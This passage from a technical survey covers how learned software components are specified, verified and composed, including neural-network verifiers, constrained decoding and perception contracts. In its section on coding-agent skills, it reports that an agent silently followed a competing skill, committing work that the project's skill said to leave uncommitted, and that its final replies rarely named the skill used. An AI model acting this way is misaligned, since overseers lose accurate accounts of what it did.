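Kästner and colleagues point to a long history of unforeseen interactions in conventional software, where engineers call them feature interactions. In telephone networks, call forwarding and call waiting both respond when someone calls a busy line, but separate teams developed them without deciding which should take precedence.

Plugins for the blogging software WordPress give a simpler example. One plugin replaces "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another replaces ":]" with a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag, even though each plugin works as described. Better descriptions wouldn't easily help. If both plugins require the author's original text, they can't run one after the other. If each must accept text that other plugins have changed arbitrarily, its developer can guarantee little about the author's post.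 Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, since 20 plugins allow over a million selections.

Components can also interact through the physical world in ways that none of their programs contain. A heater, a ceiling fan and a window controller can each work correctly while the fan blows warm air out of the window. Kästner and colleagues quote the requirements researcher Michael Jackson as saying that "the physical world has no compositionality."

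They conclude that machine learning makes an old problem worse but doesn't create a fundamentally new one, and that several old remedies still apply. Engineers can test whole systems as well as parts. They can isolate components, as Android does by keeping apps out of each other's files. They can also choose a default for unforeseen conflicts. For example, if several components of a self-driving car output different speeds, the car can use the lowest, whether the components are learned models or ordinary code.

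Once developers notice the conflict between the plugins, they can explain it from the two replacement rules and fix it for every post by running the weather plugin first. But the teddy bear caption has no such rules to compare, and a correction that works for one photograph may not work for the next. The part that resolves conflicts may itself be learned. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the captioning system's reranker could learn to rank sentences about people lower, because the language model tends to invent them. If engineers later fixed the language model, the lower ranking would start to cause errors.

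Engineers can often train one model for the whole task instead of joining several. Ordinary software mostly lacks this option, because programmers have to divide a large program that nobody can keep entirely in mind. Using one model removes the connections between models, but it also removes the intermediate outputs that people could check. Nushi and colleagues could test their corrections only because the detector's words and the candidate captions were readable.

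Users now extend coding agents with skills, which are files of written instructions for particular jobs, and these can conflict as plugins do. Conflicts between ordinary software packages usually involve declared version limits, which a tool can check before anything runs. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that when two skills do the same job, the model usually chooses between them during the run. They estimate that nearly one in four skills in a large sample of public code projects is installed alongside another that does the same job.

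In one run, a project's skill told the agent to save a handoff note without committing anything to the version history. After researchers added a similar skill, the agent used that one instead and committed the work. It completed the task both times, so a test of task completion would not have detected the difference. Across their experiments, adding a similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for an unrelated skill, without lowering task completion. When the similar skill replaced the original, only 0.9% of the agent's final replies named the skill it had used.

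A model can fail to follow a skill's rules even when they are in its prompt. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) put the full text of two skills for the same job into the prompt. Each of the seven models followed 93–99% of a skill's rules when the prompt contained only that skill, but only 61–62% when it contained both. Only one rule in each skill contradicted the other skill, yet 45–78% of outputs, depending on the model, followed every rule unique to one skill and none unique to the other. The main cause was the worked example at the end of each skill, which the models tended to imitate.

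Conventional remedies worked well here. Yan and colleagues added a fixed rule that blocked the agent's first attempt to open the competing skill, and the agent switched to the intended one in 96% of cases. Razmara and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, merge each pair of skills into one file that specified which of the two contradictory rules took precedence and included a single example that followed both skills. All seven models then followed 96–99% of the rules that could be followed together. But both remedies require someone to know before the agent runs that the two skills overlap, and to decide which should take precedence.

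## Properties that can be stated without knowing the right output

No rule determines the right caption for the photograph of the teddy bear. But if the captioning system described a bear, and then a blender after someone brightened the photograph slightly, an engineer who didn't know the right caption could still tell that at least one of the two was wrong. The requirement that slight brightening not change the object described is a partial specification, because it rules out some of the component's behaviour and leaves the rest open.

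*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) collects the requirements that researchers had placed on neural networks, the models inside most learned components, and sorts them by meaning. Several kinds are partial requirements that apply to a component on its own: robustness, monotonicity, invariance, fairness and input-output relations. These kinds overlap, and a component can satisfy any of them and still give wrong outputs.

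### Comparing two outputs

Local robustness means that small changes to one particular input x don't change the output:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ < β

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, which for pictures is often the largest change in any colour value, and β is a limit the engineers choose. Seshia and colleagues define the property through a set of wrong outputs that f(x + δ) must avoid, so someone may have to know the right label for x. The version above needs no label, so a classifier that labels a picture of a stop sign "speed limit" is still robust at that picture if it keeps the wrong label whenever the colour values change by less than β.

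Engineers can't demand identical labels for every pair of similar pictures, because a series of tiny changes can turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign, and the label has to change at some step. Global robustness therefore usually requires only that similar inputs produce similar outputs, which makes most sense when the output is a number.

Monotonicity uses an order on the inputs and another on the outputs:

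if x₁ ≤ x₂, then f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂)

Seshia and colleagues give the example of a network that decides on loans. If two applicants differ only in income and the network approves the poorer one, it should approve the richer one too. Suppose borrowers need an income of $50,000 to repay a certain loan, and the network approves everyone who earns more than $20,000. The network is monotone in income, but it approves many people who can't repay.

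Monotonicity is an example of a metamorphic relation, a rule that links a component's outputs on related inputs. Another example is a rule for a component that steers a car using a camera picture:

f(mirror(x)) = −f(x)

If a steering component turns 10 degrees left at a bend, it should turn 10 degrees right when it receives the mirror image. A component that always steers straight ahead satisfies this rule, because its angle is zero for both images, even though it would leave the road at a bend. The rule may also be wrong, since mirroring an image from a country that drives on the right puts the traffic on the left. Seshia and colleagues call a simpler relation semantic invariance. For example, a car detector's answer shouldn't depend on where the car is in the image, but a detector that never finds a car also satisfies this rule.

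### Fairness and limits on the output

Some fairness requirements are about individuals, such as the rule that similar applicants should get similar decisions. Others are about groups. Demographic parity requires a component to approve the same share of each group:

Pr(f(X) = approve | group a) = Pr(f(X) = approve | group b)

A bank that approves 30 of every 100 applicants in each group satisfies demographic parity, even if it picks the 30 who are least able to repay. No single decision can violate demographic parity, so engineers have to estimate it from a sample, with the statistical limits described earlier.

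An input-output relation has the form P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y), where P is a precondition and Q a postcondition. The contract for the tax function has the same form, but here Q may allow many outputs. For example, a component might estimate how many more hours an aircraft part will last. Engineers could require an estimate between 200 and 1,000 hours whenever vibration is low. If a part with low vibration will fail after 300 hours, an estimate of 900 meets the requirement but is dangerously wrong.

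A component that rejects every loan application is robust, monotone and fair by both definitions above. An input-output relation can exclude it, for example by requiring approval for anyone with a very high income and no debts. Properties of different kinds are therefore more useful together, although a component that satisfies all of them could still get most ordinary applications wrong.

### Searching for violations

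Rules that compare outputs make testing easier because nobody has to label the inputs. Engineers can take a million unlabelled road pictures, mirror each one and compare the model's steering angles for each pair. If a pair breaks a valid rule, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but engineers can't tell which from the test alone.

These rules don't fit directly into the contract theory described at the start, where a property is a set of allowed behaviours and one run is enough to show a violation. A single loan decision can't violate monotonicity. Seshia and colleagues point out that such properties involve pairs of runs, and that in theory they are not much harder to verify or test than ordinary ones. Engineers can treat two copies of the component as one system and check an ordinary property of it.

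Random tests easily miss rare violations, so testers often search for them, for example by repeatedly changing a picture in whatever direction most raises a wrong label's score. A failed search is weak evidence that no violation exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 60 problems, some with violations that the set's designers made hard for standard searches to find. The winning tool found violations in 45 of the problems, while the third-place tool found them in 7.

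### Proof over a region

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. It does this by calculating limits on the network's output. Consider a tiny network with one input:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Suppose engineers want to prove that y = x − max(0, x − 1) is at most 1.5 for every x from 0 to 2. The first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, because it ignores that the second term is 1 when the first reaches 2. The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the range at x = 1. Below 1, the second term is 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. From 1 up, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. These two cases prove that y never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

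Larger networks have thousands or millions of such terms, and the number of cases can double with each split. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools reduce this work with limits that depend linearly on the input, and that they run the calculations on graphics chips.

The earlier impossibility result about guarantees for individual inputs doesn't apply here, because a verifier uses the network's formula and not only examples. But the formula doesn't specify the right outputs, so a proof can only show how the network behaves, not whether its outputs are right.

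### What verifiers can handle now

The annual competition gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (93.8%). It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved.

The winner's results varied widely between sets of problems:

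| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80.0% |
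| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allowed changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers have the same basic architecture as language models, but only two or three layers, and classify about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. The winner left more than a third of the transformer problems unsolved, even though they allowed each colour value to change by at most one step out of 255. Another tool, ACT, has a recorded score of 100% on them. But the designers had removed problems with known counterexamples, so the set would rarely expose a tool that reported false proofs, and ACT gave 10 incorrect results elsewhere. Language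 models with billions of parameters are far larger than any network in this competition.

No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers. In a separate track, four tools found monotonicity violations in all 50 problems about the collision-avoidance networks. The organizers had not yet received a description of that problem set, so it isn't clear whether a good collision-avoidance system should be monotone in this way.

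If engineers know that a network has labeled a picture correctly, and small changes don't alter what the picture shows, a robustness proof also establishes that the network is right throughout the region. One network in the competition was right about 83.5% of its test pictures, and for 66.0%, a verifier proved that it stayed right under every change of up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. These proofs cover tiny regions around the test pictures, and a new picture from a camera will almost never fall inside one.

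Small pixel changes also poorly describe how a camera's pictures change in practice. Seshia and colleagues propose defining similarity by the scene, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and requiring similar outputs for pictures of similar scenes. Some competition problems define similarity this way. The winner solved 99 of 100 problems about robustness to camera movement, but those problems allowed only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

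The designers used a language model to turn each sentence and its paraphrases into points, each a list of 30 numbers, then drew a box around them. The winner found a misclassified point in 61% of the boxes, though that point may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof that a box contains no misclassified points may not cover what a user writes, because the user's wording may fall outside the box.

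Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the running network rounds its numbers, so a proof may not hold for outputs very close to a limit. Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once, and the winner did so once. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

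### Formats for language models

For language models, developers more often enforce a property of the output's form. They write a schema, which lists the fields an answer must have and the type of each one. A program then applies constrained decoding as the model writes. At each step, it works out the set A of tokens that can continue a valid answer, gives all others a probability of 0 and rescales the rest:

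q(v) = p(v)/Z for tokens v in A, where Z is the total probability of the tokens in A

Suppose a schema requires a refund decision to be "true" or "false". The model gives "unknown" a probability of 60%, "true" 25% and "false" 15%. Masking rules out "unknown", which raises the probability of "true" to 0.25/0.40 = 62.5%. The answer will be well formed, although without the mask the model would most likely have written "unknown". The developer can prevent this by adding "unknown" to the schema.

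According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), exact masking guarantees that every completed answer has the required form, but not that the model will finish or that the answer is right. An answer cut off at the length limit may lack its closing bracket. Failures can also occur before the model runs. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that a script for converting schemas into grammars failed on some schemas.

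Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) argues that the losses in earlier experiments came mostly from differences in prompts and output formats. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove that if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay fixed and the mask permits the right answer, masking can't lower that answer's probability. Masking divides the probability at each step by Z, the total probability of the permitted tokens, which is never greater than 1. In experiments on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same.

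Masking can still distort the probabilities of valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which the string 00000 gets a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17. These numbers arise if a model picks five binary digits at random and the format allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Without the mask, the model is equally likely to produce any of these 17 strings. With the mask, it still starts with 0 half the time, but then only zeros can follow.

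Nguyen and colleagues' result holds here too. If the right answer is 10110, its probability is 1/32 with or without the mask. Of the 32 possible strings, 15 are invalid, and without the mask the receiving program can reject them. With the mask, the model writes 00000 in all those cases, and the program accepts it. Constrained decoding can therefore make errors harder to detect.

### Valid and false

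Benchmarks for structured output don't all measure the same thing. *LLMStructBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, JSONSchemaBench, as a test of how fast decoding programs are, which schema features they support and how good the outputs are. *LLMStructBench* scores the validity of a document separately from the accuracy of the extracted data.

Nearly all of a model's outputs can fit a schema while many of them contain errors. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving each a text, a question and a schema, then comparing each value in the answer with a reference. On ordinary text, GPT-5.4's answers fitted the schema 99.97% of the time but matched the reference completely only 48.6% of the time. The best model got 83.0% of individual values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.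 In one case, a model returned "25 to 35" for a product's target age when the transcript gave 15 to 35, an error no schema check would catch.

The scoring was strict, so these figures overstate how often the models were wrong. "United States" counted as an error if the reference said "American", and so did a correct list in a different order. The models also ran with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible, and newer models may do better.

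Singh and colleagues also had the providers of three models enforce the schema for the meeting transcripts. The share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The share of valid answers rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4, so a developer should still check the output's format.

Besides specifying types, a schema can exclude some false answers by limiting an age to between 0 and 120, or an order number to those in a database.

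### Capabilities as a specification

Developers can also specify a component by listing its capabilities and writing tests for each. For a component that scores how positive restaurant reviews are, the list might include handling negation and recognizing sarcasm. Some tests have a fixed answer, such as a low score for "The food was not good". Others use metamorphic relations. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" shouldn't change the score, and adding "The waiter was rude" shouldn't raise it. Developers can generate hundreds of such tests from a few sentence patterns.

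Testing a model against a list of such properties can expose failures that an average score hides, such as misjudging every review that contains negation. It can also reveal changes in behavior when a provider updates the model. For example, a fixed test of whether the output mentions customer support would have caught the change that Yang and colleagues found after a minor GPT-4o update.

The main objection is that a finite list of tests is only a sample. A component that had memorized the answers would pass them all and could fail on every other review. The statistical bounds described earlier help only for sentences from the same source as the tests. A perfect score on one negation pattern is little evidence that the component will handle "I can't say I was disappointed", which has a different pattern. Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it was still unclear what tests of a neural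 network should cover.

The objection is weaker when the tests check a general rule. "Changing the city never changes the score" is a specification for all reviews, and the tests are evidence about whether the component meets it. Nobody has such a rule for sarcasm, so the examples are the most precise statement available, and two teams can accept all of them and still disagree about how to score the next review.

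### What the next component can rely on

Suppose a bank's loan component has every kind of property described here. It always returns a well-formed decision, never offers more than 5,000 dollars, is monotone in income and passes its capability tests. Verifiers have also proved it robust around a set of test applicants.

A program that explains rejections to customers can use monotonicity. If the component rejects an applicant at an income of 40,000 and would approve the same applicant at 60,000, monotonicity implies that there is a single threshold in between. The program can find it by repeatedly halving the gap, then tell the customer what income would have been enough.

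The program that pays out the loans receives one decision at a time, so it can't use monotonicity. It can rely on the format and the 5,000-dollar limit, but not on the borrower's ability to repay. Its designers have to make sure the bank can tolerate every decision these properties allow, including the wrong ones. For example, if the program pays out at most 100 loans a day, the bank can't lose more than 500,000 dollars of principal on a day's loans.

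## Contracts derived from what the whole system needs

The designers of the bank's payout program had to make sure the bank could tolerate every decision that the loan component might send. Engineers can also work in the opposite direction, by first determining which errors the rest of the system can tolerate and then using that as the component's specification. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, explain that this can be easier because a lane is hard to specify in terms of pixel brightness, while it is clear that a car with lane-keeping software should stay in its lane.

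### A lane-keeping example

Suppose a camera component estimates how far a car is to the right of the lane's centre. The true distance is d and the reading is z, both in metres, with negative numbers for the left. The car is in its lane while d is between −1 and 1. At each step, the controller moves the car left by half the reading:

next d = d − z/2

With perfect readings, the car halves its distance from the centre at every step. But many wrong readings also keep it in the lane. The next d is between −1 and 1 whenever

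2d − 2 ≤ z ≤ 2d + 2

| True position d | Permitted readings |
|---|---|
| 0 (centre) | −2 to 2 |
| 0.5 | −1 to 3 |
| 1 (right edge) | 0 to 4 |

At the right edge, a reading of 3 is wrong by 2 metres but harmless, because the car ends up half a metre left of the centre. A reading of −0.4 is wrong by only 1.4 metres, but it moves the car to 1.2 metres right of the centre, outside the lane. The harmless reading would still add more to an average error.

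The table is a small perception contract. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li and colleagues define this as a map M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of permitted readings. Let h(x, e) be the component's actual reading in state x under conditions e, such as the light and the weather. The contract must satisfy two requirements:

- Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x) for every state x and all conditions e in the stated ranges.
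- Correctness: the system stays safe if, in each state x that it reaches, the reading can be anything in M(x).

If both hold, the real system is safe, because the safety proof already covers every reading the system can get. The stated range of states has to include every state the system can reach. Li and colleagues point out that a very rough overestimate is enough, so the exact set of reachable states doesn't have to be known in advance.

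Larger sets make conformance easier but correctness harder. Suppose the camera's errors reach 0.6 metres in clear weather and 1.4 metres in fog. In clear weather, every reading is inside the sets in the table. In fog, the camera can return −0.4 at the right edge, where the contract permits only 0 to 4. Engineers could enlarge the set to include −0.4, but then the car could leave its lane. Gentler steering wouldn't help, because any negative reading at the right edge steers the car outwards. The engineers therefore have to improve the camera component or exclude fog from the operational design domain.

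Hsieh and colleagues ensured correctness first and then measured conformance. They used a simulated electric car with LaneNet, a neural network that detects lane markings, and divided the car's positions and headings into a grid of up to 160 cells. For each cell, they collected at least 300 images to find where the network's readings tended to fall, because the network was often biased. They then calculated the largest circle around that point that contained only safe readings, and checked the result against the controller's code.

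In several cells of the finest grid, over 90% of readings satisfied the contract. The share rose when the researchers tested only on two-lane roads. They warn against treating this share as the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled positions and conditions evenly, and real driving has a different mix of them.

Few readings conformed near the centre of the lane, because Hsieh and colleagues required that the car's tracking error never grow, which is stricter than requiring the car to stay in its lane. In the example above, this rule permits only readings from 0 to 0.4 when d is 0.1, so even the clear-weather camera would break the contract. They consider this a minor problem, since a car near the centre is in little danger. But the contract depends heavily on the system requirement that engineers start from. If the car only has to stay in its lane, errors of up to 2 metres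 in either direction are harmless at the centre, while at the right edge a reading more than 1 metre too low is dangerous.

### Fitting a contract to data

DaRePC, an algorithm by Li and colleagues, first fits the contract to the component's readings and then checks whether the contract is safe. It starts with a range of initial states, a range of conditions, and one set of ordinary conditions in which the system can succeed.

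1. Sample states and conditions at random and record the readings. Hoeffding's bound gives the number of samples.
2. Fit a formula for the centre of M(x), then a radius that is large enough to include a chosen share of the readings.
3. Calculate a range that covers every state the system could reach if each reading could be anything in M(x).
4. If the whole range is safe at all times, return the contract and the conditions it covers. If the whole range is unsafe at some time, return the initial states and conditions as a counterexample. Otherwise, split the initial states into smaller sets, remove conditions in which readings are far from the truth, and repeat.

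Li and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends with a contract or a counterexample if the readings fully conform, the system is safe or unsafe by some margin, and the fitted contract approaches the actual readings as the conditions narrow.

They applied it to two simulated aircraft. In the first, a plane starts about 120 metres above the ground and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes until it lands. The conditions are the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun. In the second, a drone flies through a series of gates in varying light and fog.

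| | Landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Target share of readings inside the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Share inside, sampled states and conditions | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Share inside, simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Rounds of narrowing | 12 | 23 |
| Safe flights in the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in the removed conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The algorithm mostly removed the right conditions. The landing system worked badly in most dim light, but dim light was acceptable if the sun's angle made up for it. At the same angle in normal light, glare hid the runway's markings. An engineer listing acceptable conditions by hand could easily have missed this. When the researchers allowed a wider range of starting positions, including heights from 100 to 140 metres, DaRePC returned a counterexample, and all 30 test flights from it were unsafe.

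The safety proof covers only flights in which every reading is inside the contract. In the 30 safe landings, 410 of about 30,000 readings were outside it, or about 14 per landing. The proof therefore doesn't fully cover a typical landing, and in one of the 30 the plane left the calculated range of states, although it landed safely. The safe landings are separate evidence, but they show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. For the drone, Li and colleagues lowered the target to 70% because its perception was so sensitive, so the proof covers its flights even less fully.

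### Correcting readings while the car drives

A perception contract gives the possible readings for a true state, but a moving car has the reading and needs the state. Miao, Darir and Mitra, in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract in reverse:

M⁻¹(z) = {x : z is in M(x)}

This preimage is the set of true states that could have produced the reading z. For example, if the camera reports a gap of 20 metres to the car in front and the contract allows errors of up to 5 metres, the true gap is between 15 and 25 metres. The controller then acts as if the gap were 15 metres, the riskiest possibility.

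Miao and colleagues learned the preimage directly from about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states. They used a neural network that can give many answers for one reading, and treated those answers as the preimage. They tested the method on simulated cruise control in 54 scenarios, which combined 3 roads, 6 kinds of weather and 3 steering programs. The car was safe in every scenario with perfect readings, but only in the 9 clear-weather scenarios with the real perception component. In the other 45, it left its lane or hit the car in front. The correction made 33 of these safe.

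| Steering program | Unsafe without correction | Made safe |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simple kinematic control | 15 | 15 |

The corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect readings, so the car didn't stay safe merely by stopping all the time.

Miao and colleagues traced the 12 failures to moments when the true state was outside the learned set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Some of the 33 successful drives probably included such moments too, and the table suggests that the steering program affects how much harm these moments do.

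The method also assumes that any action safe in a risky state is safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for a gap of 15 metres won't hit a car 25 metres ahead. It is less convincing for steering, because a sharp left turn can keep a car at the right edge of its lane from leaving it but would take a car at the left edge out of the lane.

### Leaving the network out

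*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives a contract without using the network or any data. Its example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera picture, and a controller steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must not leave the taxiway or turn too far from the taxiway's direction.

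The simplest version has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings, so there are nine possible readings. The researchers first check that the system is safe with perfect readings. They then allow any readings, find every way the aircraft can reach an unsafe state, and work backwards to the readings that would have prevented it. The result is the weakest assumption, which a network satisfies if and only if the system is safe with that network.

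For example, if the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, three readings are acceptable:

- on the right, pointing right
- on the right, pointing straight ahead
- in the centre, pointing right

All three readings make the controller turn left, so its behavior doesn't distinguish between them. This fits Reich's view that a signal's meaning comes from what the receiver does with it.

The weaker requirement is much easier to meet. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured how often TaxiNet confuses positions and headings, and treated the two kinds of error as independent. On these figures, the network gives exactly the right reading in this state about 31% of the time (0.602 × 0.516), but one of the three acceptable readings about 74% of the time. The reading is still dangerous in about one case in four. The method shows what the system needs, but the available network may not be able to provide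 it. DaRePC starts from what the network does, so it can also find conditions in which the network is good enough.

Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using the assumption as a monitor that stops the aircraft when a reading violates it. The monitor has no access to the true position, which the network is there to estimate, so it uses a stricter assumption about the sequence of readings alone. This guarantees safety within the model. But the chance that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. The assumption is also useful before anyone trains a network, and the researchers' industry partner uses such results to help work out its requirements.

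The calculation was fast enough for this problem. With 303 possible readings, it took 82 seconds on a laptop.

### A contract for the missing part

Contract theory has a general operation for the same problem. Suppose engineers have a contract C = (A, G) for the whole system and a contract C′ = (A′, G′) for the parts they already have. The quotient is the contract for the part that is missing:

C/C′ = (A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′))

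The missing part may assume that the outside world meets A and that the existing parts deliver G′. It must ensure both the system's guarantee G and the existing parts' assumptions A′. The last term only puts the contract into saturated form. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose designers already have the powertrain. The quotient then describes exactly those parts that would complete the vehicle.

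The quotient is the most permissive contract that works. A supplier can replace it with any contract that refines it, and the composition will still meet the system's contract.

Damera and colleagues use the quotient to delegate work to an AI agent. Their software computes the quotient and sends it to a language model as the specification of a component that the model has to write or choose. In their case study, the missing component is the controller of a simulated warehouse robot, which has to cross a worker's path and stop at a dock. The main parts of the formula are:

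| Part | What it includes |
|---|---|
| A | The worker approaches at no more than about 1.5 metres per second |
| G′ | Reports of the worker's position are at most 0.40 seconds old and overstate the distance by at most 0.30 metres |
| G | The robot stays at least 0.40 metres from the worker and reaches the dock within 90 seconds |
| A′ | The robot turns at no more than 0.8 radians per second while a person is in view |

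A quotient can mention things that the missing component can't observe. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) explains that such variables should not appear in the contract that a user receives, and the Pacti tool of Incer and colleagues can compute a stricter contract without them. The robot's controller doesn't know its true distance from the worker, for example, only a reported distance that may be old and wrong. Damera and colleagues therefore add up the worst cases. Suppose the report is 0.40 seconds old, the next command is 0.05 seconds away and the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second. The reported distance must then be at least

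0.40 + 0.30 + 0.04 + 1.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 1.64 metres

The terms are the required distance, the reporting error, small tolerances, the worker's movement and the robot's own movement.

The researchers checked 384 controller designs against this derived contract and against a "mission-only" requirement, which states the task but assumes perfect reports and omits A′. The derived contract admitted 12 designs, all of them safe even if the other parts performed as badly as their contracts allowed. The mission-only requirement admitted 112, of which 88 were unsafe in that worst case.

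One failure came directly from the omitted assumptions. The robot's localization software is accurate at rest only if the robot hasn't turned faster than 1.0 radians per second just before stopping. A controller that spun at 1.2 radians per second passed every mission-only test, but in all nine live simulations the robot reported that it had docked when it was still 0.26 metres away. The derived contract rejected this controller in every test scenario.

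The language model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, did not write a whole controller that passed its tests in six attempts under any of the instructions, so the researchers let it choose a design from the menu. With the derived contract, it chose one of the 12 safe designs. With the mission-only requirement, its first choice happened to be safe, but 3 of 20 further choices were not. One of those three designs kept the worker safe in all 30 ordinary simulations, but in a situation the researchers had searched for, where the other parts worked near their limits, it broke the distance rule in 6 of 22 runs and came within 0.14 metres of the worker.

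When the researchers gave the model the same facts in ordinary language, it also chose a safe design. One choice is too few to show whether the formal contract is better than careful instructions. A clear advantage of the quotient is that nobody has to remember which of the neighbouring components' assumptions to include, and software can recompute the quotient when one of those components changes.

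Replacing the true distance with worst cases can rule out safe designs. In an earlier test, 24 of 288 designs were safe. The exact quotient admitted all 24, but the version based on the controller's own observations admitted only 12. When reports could be up to 0.80 seconds old, 12 designs were still safe, but the observation-based version admitted none. A quotient can also be impossible to implement, for example if it requires a component to react to something before it happens.

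### Unlisted conditions and surroundings without a model

All these contracts hold only for conditions that somebody has listed. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the ones that matter. For TaxiNet, light matters a great deal. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that the network put the aircraft in the correct one of five position bands on 62.4% of 11,108 images. As with the pedestrian detector in fog, a single figure like this can hide large differences between conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that in bright light, TaxiNet recognized one state of the aircraft 475 times and mistook it for a particular other state 39 times, while in the dark the counts were 125 and 765.

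Damera and colleagues had a similar problem when they reversed the roles in their case study, keeping the controller fixed and having the language model write part of the perception software. The model's code passed the tests, but the first live run exposed a dropped laser scan, which no test scenario had included. After they added that scenario, the model rewrote the code, and the new version satisfied its contract in all 30 live simulations.

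The rest of the system also needs a mathematical model, because correctness depends on what happens after each permitted reading. Li and colleagues used equations for how a plane and a drone move. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a controller with three commands and a simplified aircraft model that jumps between a few positions. If the real aircraft drifts in a way that the model leaves out, it can leave the taxiway even when the network satisfies its contract.

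Such models exist for many vehicles, and a conventional program's code can serve as its model. For example, if a learned component reads incomes from scanned documents and a program uses them only to choose a tax bracket, any reading in the right bracket is acceptable. But suppose a language model summarizes patients' records for a doctor. To work out which omissions the hospital can tolerate, engineers would have to know how the doctor would treat each patient after reading each possible summary, and they have no equations to predict those decisions.

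## Probabilistic contracts and how they combine

Under the standard theory, a single reading outside a perception contract breaks it, so almost every learned component would count as faulty. A probabilistic contract instead states how often a component must keep its guarantee. This lets engineers accept some failures, but they then have to work out how failures in several components affect the whole system.

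Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay developed such contracts in *Probabilistic contracts* (2011), for systems whose behaviour is partly random. In a simple form, a component meets the contract (A, G) with probability at least p if

Pr(G ∪ ¬A) ≥ p

As in an ordinary contract, a run counts as a success if the guarantee holds or the surroundings break the assumption. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of success over a stated distribution of runs, so the guarantee is marginal. Refinement still works because every run that satisfies the stronger contract also satisfies the weaker one.

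This definition can hide a bad component if the assumption rarely holds. Suppose a contract covers only drives in fog, which are 10% of all drives, and the component fails on half of those in fog. It meets the contract with probability 95%, since the 90% of drives without fog count as successes. The conditional probability Pr(G | A) is only 50%. A buyer therefore needs to know which probability a supplier means.

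### Hard limits, soft limits and recovery

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses contracts with hard and soft constraints for language-model agents, which may work through many turns in one session. An agent must never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one if it recovers soon enough. The contract also has preconditions on the start of the session, and it can list corrective actions for broken soft constraints.

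Let H(t) be the share of hard constraints that hold at turn t, and S(t) the share of soft constraints. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract if, in sessions that meet the preconditions,

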